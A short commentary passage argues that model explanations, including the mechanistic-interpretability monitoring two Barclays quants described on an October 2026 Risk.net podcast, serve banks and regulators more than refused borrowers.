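The complaint that explanations serve developers better than the people affected by a decision applies even more strongly to explanations from inside a model. In October 2026, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos for the finance publication Risk.net, featured two quantitative analysts from Barclays and their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Banks have good reason to want such monitoring because they answer to regulators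 for the models they use. But it serves the bank, and a refused borrower would find a list of active features even harder to use than a SHAP chart.
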